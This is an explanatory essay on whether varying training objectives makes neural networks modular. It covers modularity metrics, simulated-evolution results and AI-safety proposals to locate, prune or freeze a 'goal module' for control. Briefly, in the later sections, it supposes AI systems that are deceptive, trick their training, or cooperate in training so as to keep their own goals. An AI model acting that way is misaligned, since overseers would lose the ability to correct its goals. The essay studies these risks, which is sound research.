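# Varying training objectives to make AI systems modular, for interpretability and control

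## Modules, objectives and how modularity is measured

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact much more within themselves than with the rest. Programmers write software in modules so that they can repair one part without reading the whole program. Nobody designs such a division into an ordinary neural network, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots and image classifiers. Training adjusts all of the network's internal numbers together, often billions of them, and the same numbers may determine both its goals and its knowledge and skills. If they do, there is no obvious way to change the goals while keeping the skills.

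Some AI safety researchers propose changing how a network is trained rather than changing the finished network. They suspect that varying the objective in the right way during training will make the network form separable parts, one of which might hold the goal (a "goal module"). Testing this requires a definition of a module and a way to measure modularity, and researchers have not agreed on either.

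### Objectives and ways to vary them

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength (weight) of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on some function of the sum. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. An objective is the rule that scores the network's behaviour. It is either a loss, which training lowers, or a reward, which training raises.

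Developers train nearly all current AI systems by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Evolutionary search scores a population of networks and replaces the poor ones with randomly altered copies of the good ones, without calculating how each parameter affects the loss. The classic demonstration that changing objectives yields modules used evolutionary search, so the result may not carry over to gradient descent.

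An experimenter can vary an objective in several ways. Under *switching*, a network that sees two handwritten digits side by side might learn to add them for a while, then to subtract them, then to add them again. A *curriculum* orders the training by difficulty or content, such as single digits before pairs, and normally does not return to earlier stages. With *mixing*, every batch (the examples behind one step of gradient descent) contains both addition and subtraction, and the training loss is a weighted sum of the two losses. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) varied those weights across 180 networks, 30 per condition. Every condition except the equal-weight control gave one task five times the loss weight of the others. The study then used ablation, which means disabling parts of a network and observing the effect, to find the part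 that each task relied on.

A finding about one of these schemes is only weak evidence about another, because they put different pressures on a network. Under mixing, the network has to handle both tasks throughout training, whereas under switching it can overwrite addition while it learns subtraction without raising its training loss until the next switch.

Modules are meant to help people inspect, edit and steer a finished system. Inspecting a network means working out what some part of it computes, using its parameters or its activations (the values its units take on a given input). Editing it means changing its parameters so that the new behaviour lasts. Steering it means changing its activations while it runs, for example by adding a fixed vector to one layer, without changing its parameters.

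### Structure and function

Structural modularity means that connections are strong within each part of a network and few or weak between parts. Functional modularity concerns what the parts do, and researchers test it by changing or removing one part and observing the behaviour. A strict version of this test, from neuroscience, is the double dissociation: damage to one region impairs function A but spares function B, and damage to a second region impairs B but spares A. Finding only the first effect is weaker evidence, since B might just be an easier task that survives any damage. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) apply the double dissociation to artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

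An overseer who wants to alter a goal needs functional modularity. Researchers often measure structural modularity instead, partly because it can be measured from the weights alone, and hope that the two go together, though they need not. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call the relation between the two unclear. They add that distinct functions often have to share information, as when knowing what an object is helps a viewer work out where it is. A network that kept these two tasks strictly separate might do both worse.

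### The modularity score

The usual measure of structural modularity comes from network science. Treat the system as a graph, a set of nodes with edges between them, and assign every node to a module. The modularity score is then

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{\substack{i,j \text{ in the}\\ \text{same module}}}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 if not. In a weighted graph, it is the strength of the edge. The degree $d_i$ is the number of edges at node $i$, and $m$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts every edge twice, which is why $2m$ appears instead of $m$. The subtracted term is the number of edges we would expect between $i$ and $j$ if every edge were cut in half and the loose ends rejoined at random. Each of the $d_i$ ends at node $i$ would then meet an end belonging to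 node $j$ with probability of about $d_j/2m$.

Suppose six nodes form two triangles, with one edge joining a corner of one triangle to a corner of the other. That makes 7 edges, so $2m = 14$. The two corner nodes on the bridge have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2. Let each triangle be a module. Inside a triangle the $A_{ij}$ add up to 6 (three edges, counted twice). The degrees add up to $2+2+3=7$, so the chance terms add up to $7 \times 7/14 = 3.5$. Each triangle contributes $6 - 3.5 = 2.5$, and

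$$Q = \frac{2.5 + 2.5}{14} = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36.$$

In words, 6/7 of the edges lie inside modules where chance would put half of them there, and the difference is 5/14.

Q depends on how the nodes are assigned to modules. If all six nodes are in one module, Q is 0. If the two bridge nodes form one module and each remaining pair forms another, Q is 4/49, or about 0.08. Researchers therefore search for the assignment with the highest Q and report that value. An exact search is infeasible for large graphs, so they approximate the maximum.

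Searching for a maximum creates a problem of its own, because even a random graph has some lucky division with a positive score. Studies of simulated evolution accordingly use a normalised version,

$$Q_m = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average score of comparable networks with randomly placed edges and $Q_{\max}$ is the highest score that a network with the same degrees could reach. A value near 0 means no more modular than chance; 1 is the ceiling.

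### Why a neural network is not simply a graph

Applying Q requires turning the network into a graph, and no way of doing so is clearly right. The obvious choice is to use the absolute size of each weight as the strength of an edge, but this can overstate the connection between modules because weights can cancel. Suppose a unit in one module sends the same signal to two units in another, and those two feed a third unit with weights of +1 and −1. If the two middle units receive nothing else, the third always gets zero, so no information reaches it from the first module despite the strong edges between the modules.

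The graph can also change while the computation stays the same. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, describes how this happens with ReLU units, which pass on positive sums and output zero otherwise. If all the weights into such a unit are multiplied by 10 and all the weights out of it are divided by 10, the network computes the same function but its edge strengths change. Training that rewards a clusterable weight graph can therefore improve the graph's score by rescaling weights, without making the network more modular in any useful sense. Filan rescales the weights after every training step to prevent this.

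The graph can instead be built from how units behave, but the resulting groups depend on which behaviour is measured. Lange and colleagues compared eight measures of how similar two units are. Four are upstream measures, based on whether the units respond alike across inputs or are sensitive to the same changes in an input. The other four are downstream measures, based on whether the units push the output in similar directions or whether the effect of one on the loss depends on the other. The researchers trained over 300 small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and for each measure found the grouping of units that maximised Q. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings, as did the downstream measures. There was little agreement between upstream and downstream groupings, and training only weakly increased it.

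Lange and colleagues' result on dropout is another reason to be cautious about Q. Dropout silences random units during training, and they had expected it to spread functions out and lower Q. In their smaller networks it raised Q more than any other form of regularisation they tried, because groups of units had become near-copies of each other, presumably so that one could stand in when another was silenced. Such groups score well but are not modules in the sense an engineer would want. Lange and colleagues concede that digit recognition may not have a natural modular solution, and the two families might agree more closely on more structured tasks.

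A group of AI safety researchers who began studying what makes networks modular in 2022 had the same problem. In their early work, a measure based on the size of the weights and one based on derivatives gave very different results. One could show statistically significant modularity in a network where the other showed none.

Later work has mostly responded by measuring several things at once. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) proposes "isolation", the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it (3 edges out of 4, or 0.75, for each triangle above). It also proposes checking how closely the modules found from weights match those found from correlated activations. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) computes Q from correlations between units and adds indices for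 how far two groups of units divide the inputs and outputs between them, which Q does not measure.

### How modular ordinary networks are

To tell whether varied objectives add modularity, we need to know how modular networks are without them. Most of the evidence on this comes from Filan and his collaborators, who use a different score, the normalised cut or n-cut. They calculate the fraction of each cluster's total degree that comes from edges leaving the cluster, then add up these fractions. A lower n-cut means that the network is more clusterable. The two triangles have an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29.

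As a control, they shuffle the weights within each layer and measure again. In an early paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), they compared each trained network with 320 shuffled copies, after pruning (deleting weak connections). Every network trained on images of clothing was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies, as were two-thirds of those trained on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this was true of only 1 of the 10 networks, and 5 were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies.

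Even the positive results are modest. In Filan's dissertation, pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout and divided into ten clusters have an average n-cut of 6.69, against 7.42 for their shuffled versions. Each of the ten networks has a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffled versions, so the difference is not due to chance. But on average, about 67% of a cluster's connection weight still leads out of it, compared with 74% after shuffling. With two clusters instead of ten, the networks had no advantage over their shuffled versions.

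This partly explains why published findings seem to contradict each other. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers as often highly clusterable, and Filan found that all six of the large ImageNet classifiers he tested were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found that pretrained models form "highly enmeshed clusters". Both can be true, because a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled versions and still have many connections between its clusters. The 2022 group also gave a secondhand report, attributed to Filan, that his team found no modularity beyond chance when it repeated its experiments with a different measure. The report gave no numbers, and Filan's later dissertation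 keeps the positive findings, so the report is best read as a sign that those findings depend on the measure.

Two of Filan's experiments bear on whether varied training produces modules. In one, he mixed MNIST with a second dataset in which the task was to count vertical lines. If separate regions had specialised in the two kinds of image, the mixed networks should have had lower n-cuts than networks trained on either dataset alone. Instead, their n-cuts fell in between. With dropout, the n-cuts were 6.85 for lines, 8.35 for digits, and 6.93 and 7.78 for two kinds of mixture. Filan does not rely on this result, because the line-counting task was artificial and the networks generalised badly on it. In the other experiment, he trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. Networks that memorised the labels became more clusterable than their shuffles, by about as much as networks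 trained on real images, while networks that failed to learn the labels did not. Random labels contain no subtasks to divide up, so clusterability can rise with learning of any sort, and a rise during training is poor evidence that the network has split a problem into meaningful pieces.

### Testing parts by what they do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters of units found from weights or activations perform distinct functions. They disabled each cluster's units within a layer and compared the loss of accuracy with that from disabling random groups of the same size in the same layer. They also checked whether the units in a cluster respond to a common feature of the input. Unusually important clusters appeared more often than chance would predict, although clusters were not always more important than random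 groups on average. Units in a cluster shared features more reliably than units in random groups, but the shared features did not correspond to the classes the network was sorting images into.

All of this work assumes that a module is a set of units, which Saha and colleagues dispute. Suppose one unit in a network carries $a+b$ and another carries $a-b$. Disabling either unit damages both quantities, so the network is not modular when measured by units. But the sum of the two units depends only on $a$ and their difference only on $b$, so one can remove either quantity without affecting the other. The modules in this network are directions in the space of activations (subspaces) rather than sets of units.

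Saha and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, which process input step by step, trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. For one pair of unrelated tasks, they measured double dissociation with an index that rises with selective damage and falls with collateral damage. Networks with tanh units, which squash their sums smoothly into the range from −1 to 1, had looked non-modular in earlier work. They scored 0.00 when units were removed directly, 0.37 when the activation space was rotated first, and 0.47 with a more general linear transformation. Networks with softplus units, whose output is never negative, scored 0.59 by units, 0.73 with a rotation and 0.70 with a linear transformation. Since every rotation is also a linear transformation, the drop from 0.73 to 0.70 suggests that the search does not always find the best split, and the authors say it is sensitive to its settings.

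A flexible enough transformation might create a separation that the network itself does not use. For the recurrent networks, ablation on held-out data reasonably addresses this concern. Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In those models, they tested only whether each subspace groups similar inputs together, not whether ablating it changes behaviour. The method also requires the experimenter to name two functions beforehand and supply examples that isolate each. For content and style, the examples show the same scene in different artistic styles. Using the method to look for a system's goal would require situations in which the goal differs but the skills in use stay the same.

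## Proposals to vary goals in training so that a separate goal module forms

The idea that varied goals produce modular systems comes from biology. John Wentworth's 2019 post *Evolution of Modularity* brought it to AI alignment researchers by summarising a chapter of Uri Alon's textbook on systems biology. Living things are modular at many scales, from proteins whose subunits still work when fused to other proteins, up to organs, but simulated evolution usually produces systems that aren't modular. Alon and his co-author Kashtan traced the difference to how the goal changes. When they replaced one or two pieces of the objective every 20 generations and left the rest alone, their simulations produced modular circuits.

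On this account, a system develops separate parts for requirements that change independently. Different bacteria need to follow different chemicals, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. The ribosome, which assembles proteins, does a job that hardly changes, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Wentworth offers such cases as qualitative support and says he has seen no quantitative evidence that natural evolution works this way. He makes no proposal about training AI, but the account suggests that the goal may end up in a part of its own if it keeps changing during training while the same skills stay useful.

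### Removing the part that pursues goals

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, considered how people could use a separate goal module in *Shaping safer goals*, a sequence of posts that he labels speculative brainstorming. He distinguishes architectural modularity, which engineers create by combining several networks and training each on a different objective, from emergent modularity, which appears when a single network divides into parts during training. He requires emergent modularity to be functional as well as structural. He does not require a module's information to be unavailable to other modules, although some philosophers of mind do.

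If one module is responsible for an agent's pursuit of goals, or for deception, Ngo suggests setting its weights to zero, which he calls module pruning. This would also damage useful abilities, so developers would then train the network further and hope those abilities return without the unwanted module. He thinks finding a region should be much easier than reading a network's individual thoughts. Neuroscientists, for example, can identify which brain regions handle language without knowing how those regions work.

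Ngo also suggests, with even more hesitation, that developers might train an agent to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour develops in modules they can delete. If it spreads through the network instead, the developers will have taught the agent something harmful that they cannot remove.

An earlier post in the sequence proposes a curriculum for building safer systems. It relies on modules but does nothing to create them. Training would start with agents competing in a shared environment, then move to general tasks in a large simulation, then to limited tasks such as games, and finally to answering questions. Ngo expects the early stages to build intelligence more easily and the later ones to be safer. An agent could carry dangerous motivations from the early stages into the later ones, so he would find the part responsible for goal-directed thinking and remove it before the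 next stage. The agent would then have to develop a new motivational system, and he hopes the later stages would encourage only bounded goals.

These proposals require goal pursuit to be separable from the rest of an agent's thinking. One reader objected that even a question-answering system needs some goal pursuit. To suggest a good advertising slogan, for example, it may have to model customers and search for whatever would win them over. If so, removing the machinery for pursuing goals would also make the system worse at answering questions. Ngo treats the question as open and suggests testing how separable goal-directed thinking is from knowledge of the world in reinforcement learners (systems trained by reward).

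### Varying the goal, or varying the skills

The group that began studying modularity at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, with Wentworth as mentor, made a more specific proposal. Its posts appear in the sequence *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem would show what internal structure a system must have if some process selects it for doing well under given conditions. The group wanted such theorems for modularity, partly because it hoped to get agents to form their goals as separate modules.

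The proposal first needed a definition of a modular change of goal. Switching between two objectives, $L_1$ and $L_2$, is modular if some network does well on $L_1$, another does well on $L_2$, and the two have identical parameters except inside a single module. For example, changing one module could turn a maze agent that fetches keys into one that fetches coins. A reader pointed out that this definition is too broad. If each task needs only 10% of a network's parameters, one can call that 10% the module and leave the idle 90% unchanged, so every pair of objectives qualifies. The group that proposed the definition accepted the objection and had no fix ready.

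They expected training to produce modular networks because such networks should adapt faster. In a tangled network, moving from $L_1$ to $L_2$ might mean changing almost every parameter. If only a module containing a tenth of the parameters has to change, the search covers a tenth as many dimensions. They had not at first considered that some tangled network might happen to need an even smaller change. Switching repeatedly between the same two goals could select such a network, which was one of their explanations for failing to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's result with neural networks. They therefore proposed randomly sampled varying goals, which are drawn from a set of related goals so large that the network rarely or never trains on the same one twice. An agent trained on only two goals might learn just to switch between keys and coins, instead of developing the desired module that could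 represent any goal.

The group sketched two designs for producing a goal module and called them a vague idea, many months away. In the first, a reinforcement learner moves around a small two-dimensional world. Its objective changes during training, but every objective requires the same navigation skills. A connection cost (a penalty on the number, strength or length of connections) might further encourage modularity. The group hoped that the agent would develop an explicit module for slotting in objectives, which people could then examine.

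This sketch does not specify how the agent learns which objective applies. The experimenter might supply a goal cue, an input that identifies the current objective. The agent could then keep the same weights throughout, and its "goal module" might only interpret cues. Without a cue, the weights have to change after every switch, which better fits the group's definition of a modular change. The group also proposed a related experiment for image networks, in which the changing objective affects the network only through the loss.

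The second design keeps the goal fixed and varies what the agent has to do to achieve it. A coin-seeking agent might have to swim in one environment and open doors in another. According to the biological account, swimming and door-opening should separate from each other and from whatever stays constant. But if the goal never changes, training puts little pressure on the network to represent it in one place. Each skill could include its own tendency to head for coins, so there would be no single place to look for the goal.

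A connection cost may also divide an agent in ways unrelated to its goals. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* applied a connection cost to small reinforcement learners in grid worlds. In two of the environments, the networks consistently split into one module for horizontal movement and one for vertical. This is a sensible way to divide navigation, but it does not separate the agent's goal from how it reaches that goal. As the connection cost rose further, the networks came to use only information about the goal, and past a certain threshold their performance collapsed.

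### Agents trained on one goal and then another

Nobody appears to have published a test of either design as the group described it. The closest experiment is probably in Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. Twelve agents had a single goal. Another 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for 3 million more. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 276 pairs of objects.

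The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Agents trained on a second goal still valued features of the first goal that played no part in the second. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second goal's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

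Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal adjusts the values of only the features that the model links to that goal, until the goal reaches a target value. Suppose the target is 2, all features are equally easy to learn, and they do not affect one another. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it starts with a value of 1 because it is red. Training adds the missing 1 in equal parts to its two features, so "red" rises to 1.5 and "ring" to 0.5. The red cross is now worth 2.5 and the red ring 2, so in this simplified case the agent prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on.

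If the agents had a separate slot for the current goal, the second stage of training should have removed the first goal from it, but it did not. This is some evidence against expecting such a slot from ordinary training. It is weaker evidence against the group's design, which calls for many goal switches and perhaps a connection cost, because Brown and Young switched goals only once and added no pressure for modularity. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, and a version of their model that ignores the order of the goals predicted choices almost as well. Their full model describes an agent's preferences with ten numbers, while the network has 4.8 million parameters. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that goals have a compact description, but the model describes only behaviour and does not locate anything inside the network.

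There has been some progress on theory as well. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves selection theorems for agents that bet on what will happen after a given series of actions. One result concerns bets that fall into separate blocks. Let $p_i$ be the share of bets in block $i$, and let $\bar\delta$ be the agent's average regret, the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. Call a bet confident if its odds are at least $\gamma$ away from 50%. Now draw two histories that end in the same observation, and a bet from block $i$. The probability that the agent's memory fails to tell the histories apart even though they call for opposite confident bets is at most

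$$\frac{2\bar\delta}{p_i\,c(\gamma)}, \qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

The bound is 12% for four equal blocks, confident bets at odds of 75% or more, and an average regret of 1%. As regret approaches zero, the memory has to keep the relevant distinctions in every block.

Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but a goal module needs a different kind. A single undivided memory can satisfy the bound. In the earlier example, the units carrying $a+b$ and $a-b$ preserve every distinction between values of $a$ and of $b$, yet neither quantity has its own unit. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect goals and skills to occupy separate parts.

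### Finding the goal and freezing it

The camp group also imagined how people might use a goal module to align a much more capable system. They would start with a system too weak to do real harm or trick its training process, and simple enough to understand with their tools. That would let them correct its goals by trial and error. They would then find and freeze the parameters that hold the goals, and train the rest of the system to superhuman capability. This second phase would have to favour using the frozen goals over forming new ones. If all this worked, the result would be a superintelligent system with the values of its weaker predecessor. The group asked whether it could work and answered that they "highly doubt it". They offered the scenario to show why basic research on modularity might matter.

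The scenario requires that a goal module form and that people find it. The evidence above gives little assurance that one will form. The first of the two designs would at least make it easier to find, since it varies the goal while the skills stay the same. But a very modular system could still be hard to search. According to a commentary on Ngo's sequence, training might produce a huge number of loosely coupled modules, several of which involve motivations. Freezing one motivational module would leave the others free to change.

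The module must also control behaviour. A part of the network might track the current goal accurately, perhaps because the information helps to predict rewards, while other parts determine the agent's actions. Looking at activations cannot rule this out. A better test would be to move the module's parameters from an agent that seeks keys into an otherwise identical agent that seeks coins, and see whether the second agent then seeks keys.

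A module that controls behaviour at first may later stop doing so. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that we should expect AIs to have motivations that cause behaviour which gets those motivations selected. On this view, a frozen goal is safe from replacement only as long as pursuing it earns about as much reward as any alternative would. If pursuing another goal earns more, training can build that goal in the unfrozen parameters and train the rest of the network to ignore the frozen one. Similarly, in Brown and Young's model, training keeps adding to the values until the current goal has reached its target value, and then they stop changing.

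There is a further problem with freezing that would remain even if the network went on using the module. Suppose the module scores a situation $x$ as

$$g(x) = w \cdot f_\theta(x),$$

where $w$ is the frozen weights and $f_\theta(x)$ is what the rest of the network feeds into the module, which depends on the unfrozen parameters $\theta$. Say that the module receives two signals, one for keys and one for coins, and that $w = (1, 0)$. The agent values keys. Now let later training rearrange the network so that the first signal stands for coins and the second for keys. Every unfrozen part that reads these signals can adjust, so the agent navigates as well as before. The module cannot adjust. Its weights are exactly what they were, and the agent now values coins.

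A complete swap is unlikely, but partial drift should be expected as a system learns new concepts and reorganises old ones. Training can also steer the drift. Gradient descent can calculate how the module's inputs affect the loss even when the module's weights are fixed, so if the reward favours coins, training can change the inputs until the module responds to coins. If the reward favours keys, training will tend to correct the drift, but then the reward is keeping the goal in place and freezing the module has added little. Freezing the inputs as well would keep the goal's meaning steady, but it would tie the goal to the concepts of the weak early system, which may be too crude for the situations a superhuman system would meet.

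A related plan, which its author calls a story built on unproven guesses, accepts that the meaning of a system's goals must change. Developers would give the system simple goals like a small child's, such as finding it bad when people are sad, and link them to concepts that grow as the system learns. The author expects these goals to mature into something like adult human preferences, because that usually happens in people. Developers would then train the parts that do not hold goals, and the system would cooperate because it would also want to keep its goals. That might help against drift if the system understood its own workings well enough to notice the drift and could influence its training, but it would defend mistaken goals just as readily.

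## How switching between related goals produced modules in simulated evolution

The biological account that Wentworth summarised rests largely on simulations Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published in 2005 in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They evolved logic circuits and, separately, small neural networks. In both cases, they compared fixed-goal training with modularly varying goals, which switched between tasks that combine the same subgoals in different ways.

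### Logic circuits and an eight-pixel retina

The circuits consisted of NAND gates, which output 0 when both of their inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. Enough of these gates can compute any logical function. Each circuit received four bits, and the two goals were

$$G_1 = (X \text{ XOR } Y)\ \text{AND}\ (Z \text{ XOR } W), \qquad G_2 = (X \text{ XOR } Y)\ \text{OR}\ (Z \text{ XOR } W),$$

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.

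For the input X = 1, Y = 0, Z = 1, W = 1, the first XOR gives 1 and the second gives 0. $G_1$ combines these results with AND, which gives 0, while $G_2$ combines them with OR, which gives 1. Both goals use the same two XORs and differ only in the last operation. AND and OR disagree whenever exactly one of the XORs gives 1, which happens for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. So a circuit that is perfect for one goal gets half of its answers wrong immediately after a switch.

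The goal switched every 20 generations. A later paper from the same group, *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009), shows typical outcomes. Evolution under $G_1$ alone produced compact circuits without separate parts, such as one with 10 gates. Switching produced slightly larger circuits, such as one with 11 gates that had an XOR module for each pair of inputs and a third module for the AND or OR. After each switch, mutations that rewired a few connections spread quickly through the population. The goals have to share parts, because switching between unrelated goals usually produced no modules. In the summary of his doctoral thesis, Kashtan reports the same pattern for simulated RNA molecules, and says that the modular systems were not the best for any single goal but adapted rapidly when the goal changed.

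The neural networks took input from a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Certain patterns counted as an object on the left half (L) or the right half (R). Networks that evolved only to detect "L and R" were not modular. When the goal alternated between "L and R" and "L or R", Kashtan and Alon reported networks with one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined their signals. As in the circuits, only the final part had to change when the goal switched.

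### Why evolution might favour modules

The retina task is small enough to quantify the AI Safety Camp group's argument that a modular network leaves less to search through after a switch in goals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks on the same task. Each network had 129 adjustable values (connection strengths and thresholds) with five possible settings each, so there were about $10^{90}$ possible networks.

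Suppose that evolution has produced a modular network for "L and R". The last two units before the output unit each output +1 if their side of the retina contains its object and −1 if not. The output unit adds these two signals to its threshold value and outputs yes if the total is zero or more. With a threshold value of −1, the total is 1 when both objects are present, −1 when only one is, and −3 when neither is, so the network computes "and". If a mutation raises the threshold value, which is one of the network's 129 values, by one step to 0, the totals become 2, 0 and −2, and the network computes "or".

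In Clune and colleagues' simulations, each unit's threshold has a 1 in 24 chance of changing per generation, and half of those changes are upward, so among 1,000 copies of this network, about 20 would get the required upward change in a single generation. A non-modular network may need many values to change together, and a mutation that corrects its answer to one pattern is likely to spoil its answer to another.

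This explains why a modular network would do well after a switch, but not how one arises. Selection acts on current performance, so between switches a modular network has no advantage over a non-modular one that performs equally well. It can gain an advantage only if switches come often enough for fast adaptation to matter. Clune and colleagues point out that selection for adaptability cannot begin until some networks are modular enough to adapt faster than the others. Switching goals might therefore be better at strengthening existing modules than at producing the first ones.

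It is also hard to say in general which pairs of goals should have this effect. The circuit goals fit the camp group's definition of a modular change, since two circuits can be perfect for $G_1$ and $G_2$ respectively and differ only in the last module. But the definition only requires that such a pair exist, and gives no reason to think that evolution or training would find it. The objection that spare parameters let almost any two goals qualify is most damaging for heavily overparameterised networks (ones with far more parameters than the task requires), because they have plenty of room to hold a separate solution to each goal. To keep things simple, the group considered only such networks when it wrote the definition, and took "doing well" to mean reaching the lowest possible loss. The objection is weaker for an 11-gate circuit, which has very little spare room.

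In their 2009 paper, Kashtan and colleagues avoid this problem by defining modularity in terms of the goals themselves. A goal is modular if its inputs and outputs can be divided into groups so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs. Spare parameters don't affect whether a goal meets this definition, and most goals with more than two inputs and outputs don't meet it. The retina task doesn't meet it either, because its single output depends on both halves of the retina. This stricter definition fits the paper's model better than it fits the experiments the model was meant to explain.

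### A model that can be solved exactly

The 2009 model replaces the network with a matrix $A$, a table of connection strengths that turns a list of inputs $v$ into a list of outputs $Av$. If $u$ is the desired output, the fitness of the matrix is

$$F(A) = F_0 - \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 - \lVert Av - u \rVert^2 .$$

The middle term penalises strong connections, scaled by the small number $\varepsilon$, and the last term penalises wrong outputs. The simplest version has two inputs and two outputs, and the modular solution connects each output only to its own input.

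Suppose the first goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and the second is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The first output is $a_{11}v_1 + a_{12}v_2$, so the first goal requires $a_{11} + a_{12} = 1$ and the second requires $a_{11} - a_{12} = 1$. The solutions to each condition form a line, and the two lines cross only at $a_{11} = 1$ and $a_{12} = 0$, which is the modular solution. The second output works the same way.

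If the first goal never changes, the cost term determines which solution on that goal's line evolution reaches. The squares of the two values add up to 1 for the modular solution (1, 0) and to ½ for (½, ½). Evolution under a fixed goal therefore ends at (½, ½), where the output depends equally on both inputs.

To see what switching does, assume as Kashtan and colleagues do that each strength changes in proportion to the slope of the fitness. Write $s = a_{11} + a_{12}$ for the sum of the two strengths and $d = a_{11} - a_{12}$ for their difference. Under the first goal,

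$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -4(s-1) - 2\varepsilon s, \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = -2\varepsilon d .$$

Under the first goal, the sum moves quickly to about 1, while the difference shrinks very slowly towards 0. Under the second goal, the difference moves quickly to about 1 and the sum shrinks slowly.

If the matrix starts at (0.2, 0.4), the first goal brings the sum to 1 and hardly affects the difference, which gives about (0.4, 0.6). After a switch, the second goal brings the difference to 1 and hardly affects the sum, which gives about (1, 0), so one switch is enough to reach the modular solution. Further switching keeps the matrix there, because each goal quickly corrects the slow drift that occurs under the other. This works as long as the time between switches is well below $1/\varepsilon$. With slower switching, the matrix drifts as it would under a fixed goal. The model also converges much faster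 under switching than under a fixed goal, which affects how much compute such training needs.

When switching stops, the modules decay. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the first goal stays in force. The difference between the two strengths halves about every 35 units of time, so after 35 units they have moved from (1, 0) to about (0.75, 0.25), and they keep moving towards (½, ½). An error in their sum halves much faster, in about 0.17 units. The output stays almost exactly right throughout, so someone watching only the system's performance would not notice the modules disappearing. Kashtan and colleagues found the same decay in larger versions of the model, over a time of about $1/\varepsilon$, and concluded that goals have to keep varying to maintain modules. This counts against any plan to form modules early and then train a system for a long time on a single reward.

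The model leaves out an important constraint on the circuits, which is that no circuit can satisfy both $G_1$ and $G_2$. In the model, one matrix satisfies both goals, so once evolution finds that matrix, nothing has to change after a switch. To make the model more like the circuits, Kashtan and colleagues tried pairs of goals whose modular solutions differ slightly, by 0.1 in one example. The matrix still became modular, and then moved back and forth between the two solutions, provided that each goal lasted long enough for the matrix to reach that goal's solution.

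In the basic model, modularity depends on having two goals that together determine a solution neither determines alone, not on switching between them. The proof for very rapid switching averages the fitness under the two goals, and this average peaks at the modular solution, so mixing the goals would work just as well.

The solution that two goals share need not be modular. With three or more inputs and outputs, two randomly chosen goals usually have no solution in common, and the matrix keeps moving around a point that performs poorly on both. Occasionally, two non-modular goals share a solution, and evolution under switching finds it quickly, but it is not modular. In this model, switching leads to whatever solution the goals share, so it produces modules when the experimenter has chosen goals that share a modular one.

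### Attempts to repeat the retina result

The AI Safety Camp group reported that its attempt to replicate the 2005 paper had "mostly failed". The group evolved neural networks on the retina task and got non-modular networks with both fixed and switching goals. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the method of selecting parents made no difference.

The group changed parts of the original experiment. It left out the logic circuits because the neural networks were easier to implement, and it used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon's for choosing which networks reproduced. The group argued that a cause general enough to explain modularity in nature should produce modules despite such changes. That is a reasonable standard for a biological theory, but the group did not list the number of generations between switches among the settings it varied, and other work suggests that this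 number matters a great deal.

Clune and colleagues had already tried switching goals on the retina task in their 2013 study. Switching between "L and R" and "L or R" raised modularity at some rates of change but had little effect when the goal changed too slowly. At the best rates, it produced networks about as modular as those that evolved under a connection cost. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) describe the effect as fragile, noting that it appears only at certain frequencies of change and can fail with other types of network.

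The camp group suspected that repeated switching had selected tangled networks tuned to that one switch, though it could not rule out that its search was unable to find modular ones. A fixed goal does not favour these tuned networks. Under repeated switching, however, they adapt at least as fast as modular networks would, and there may be many more of them than modular ones.

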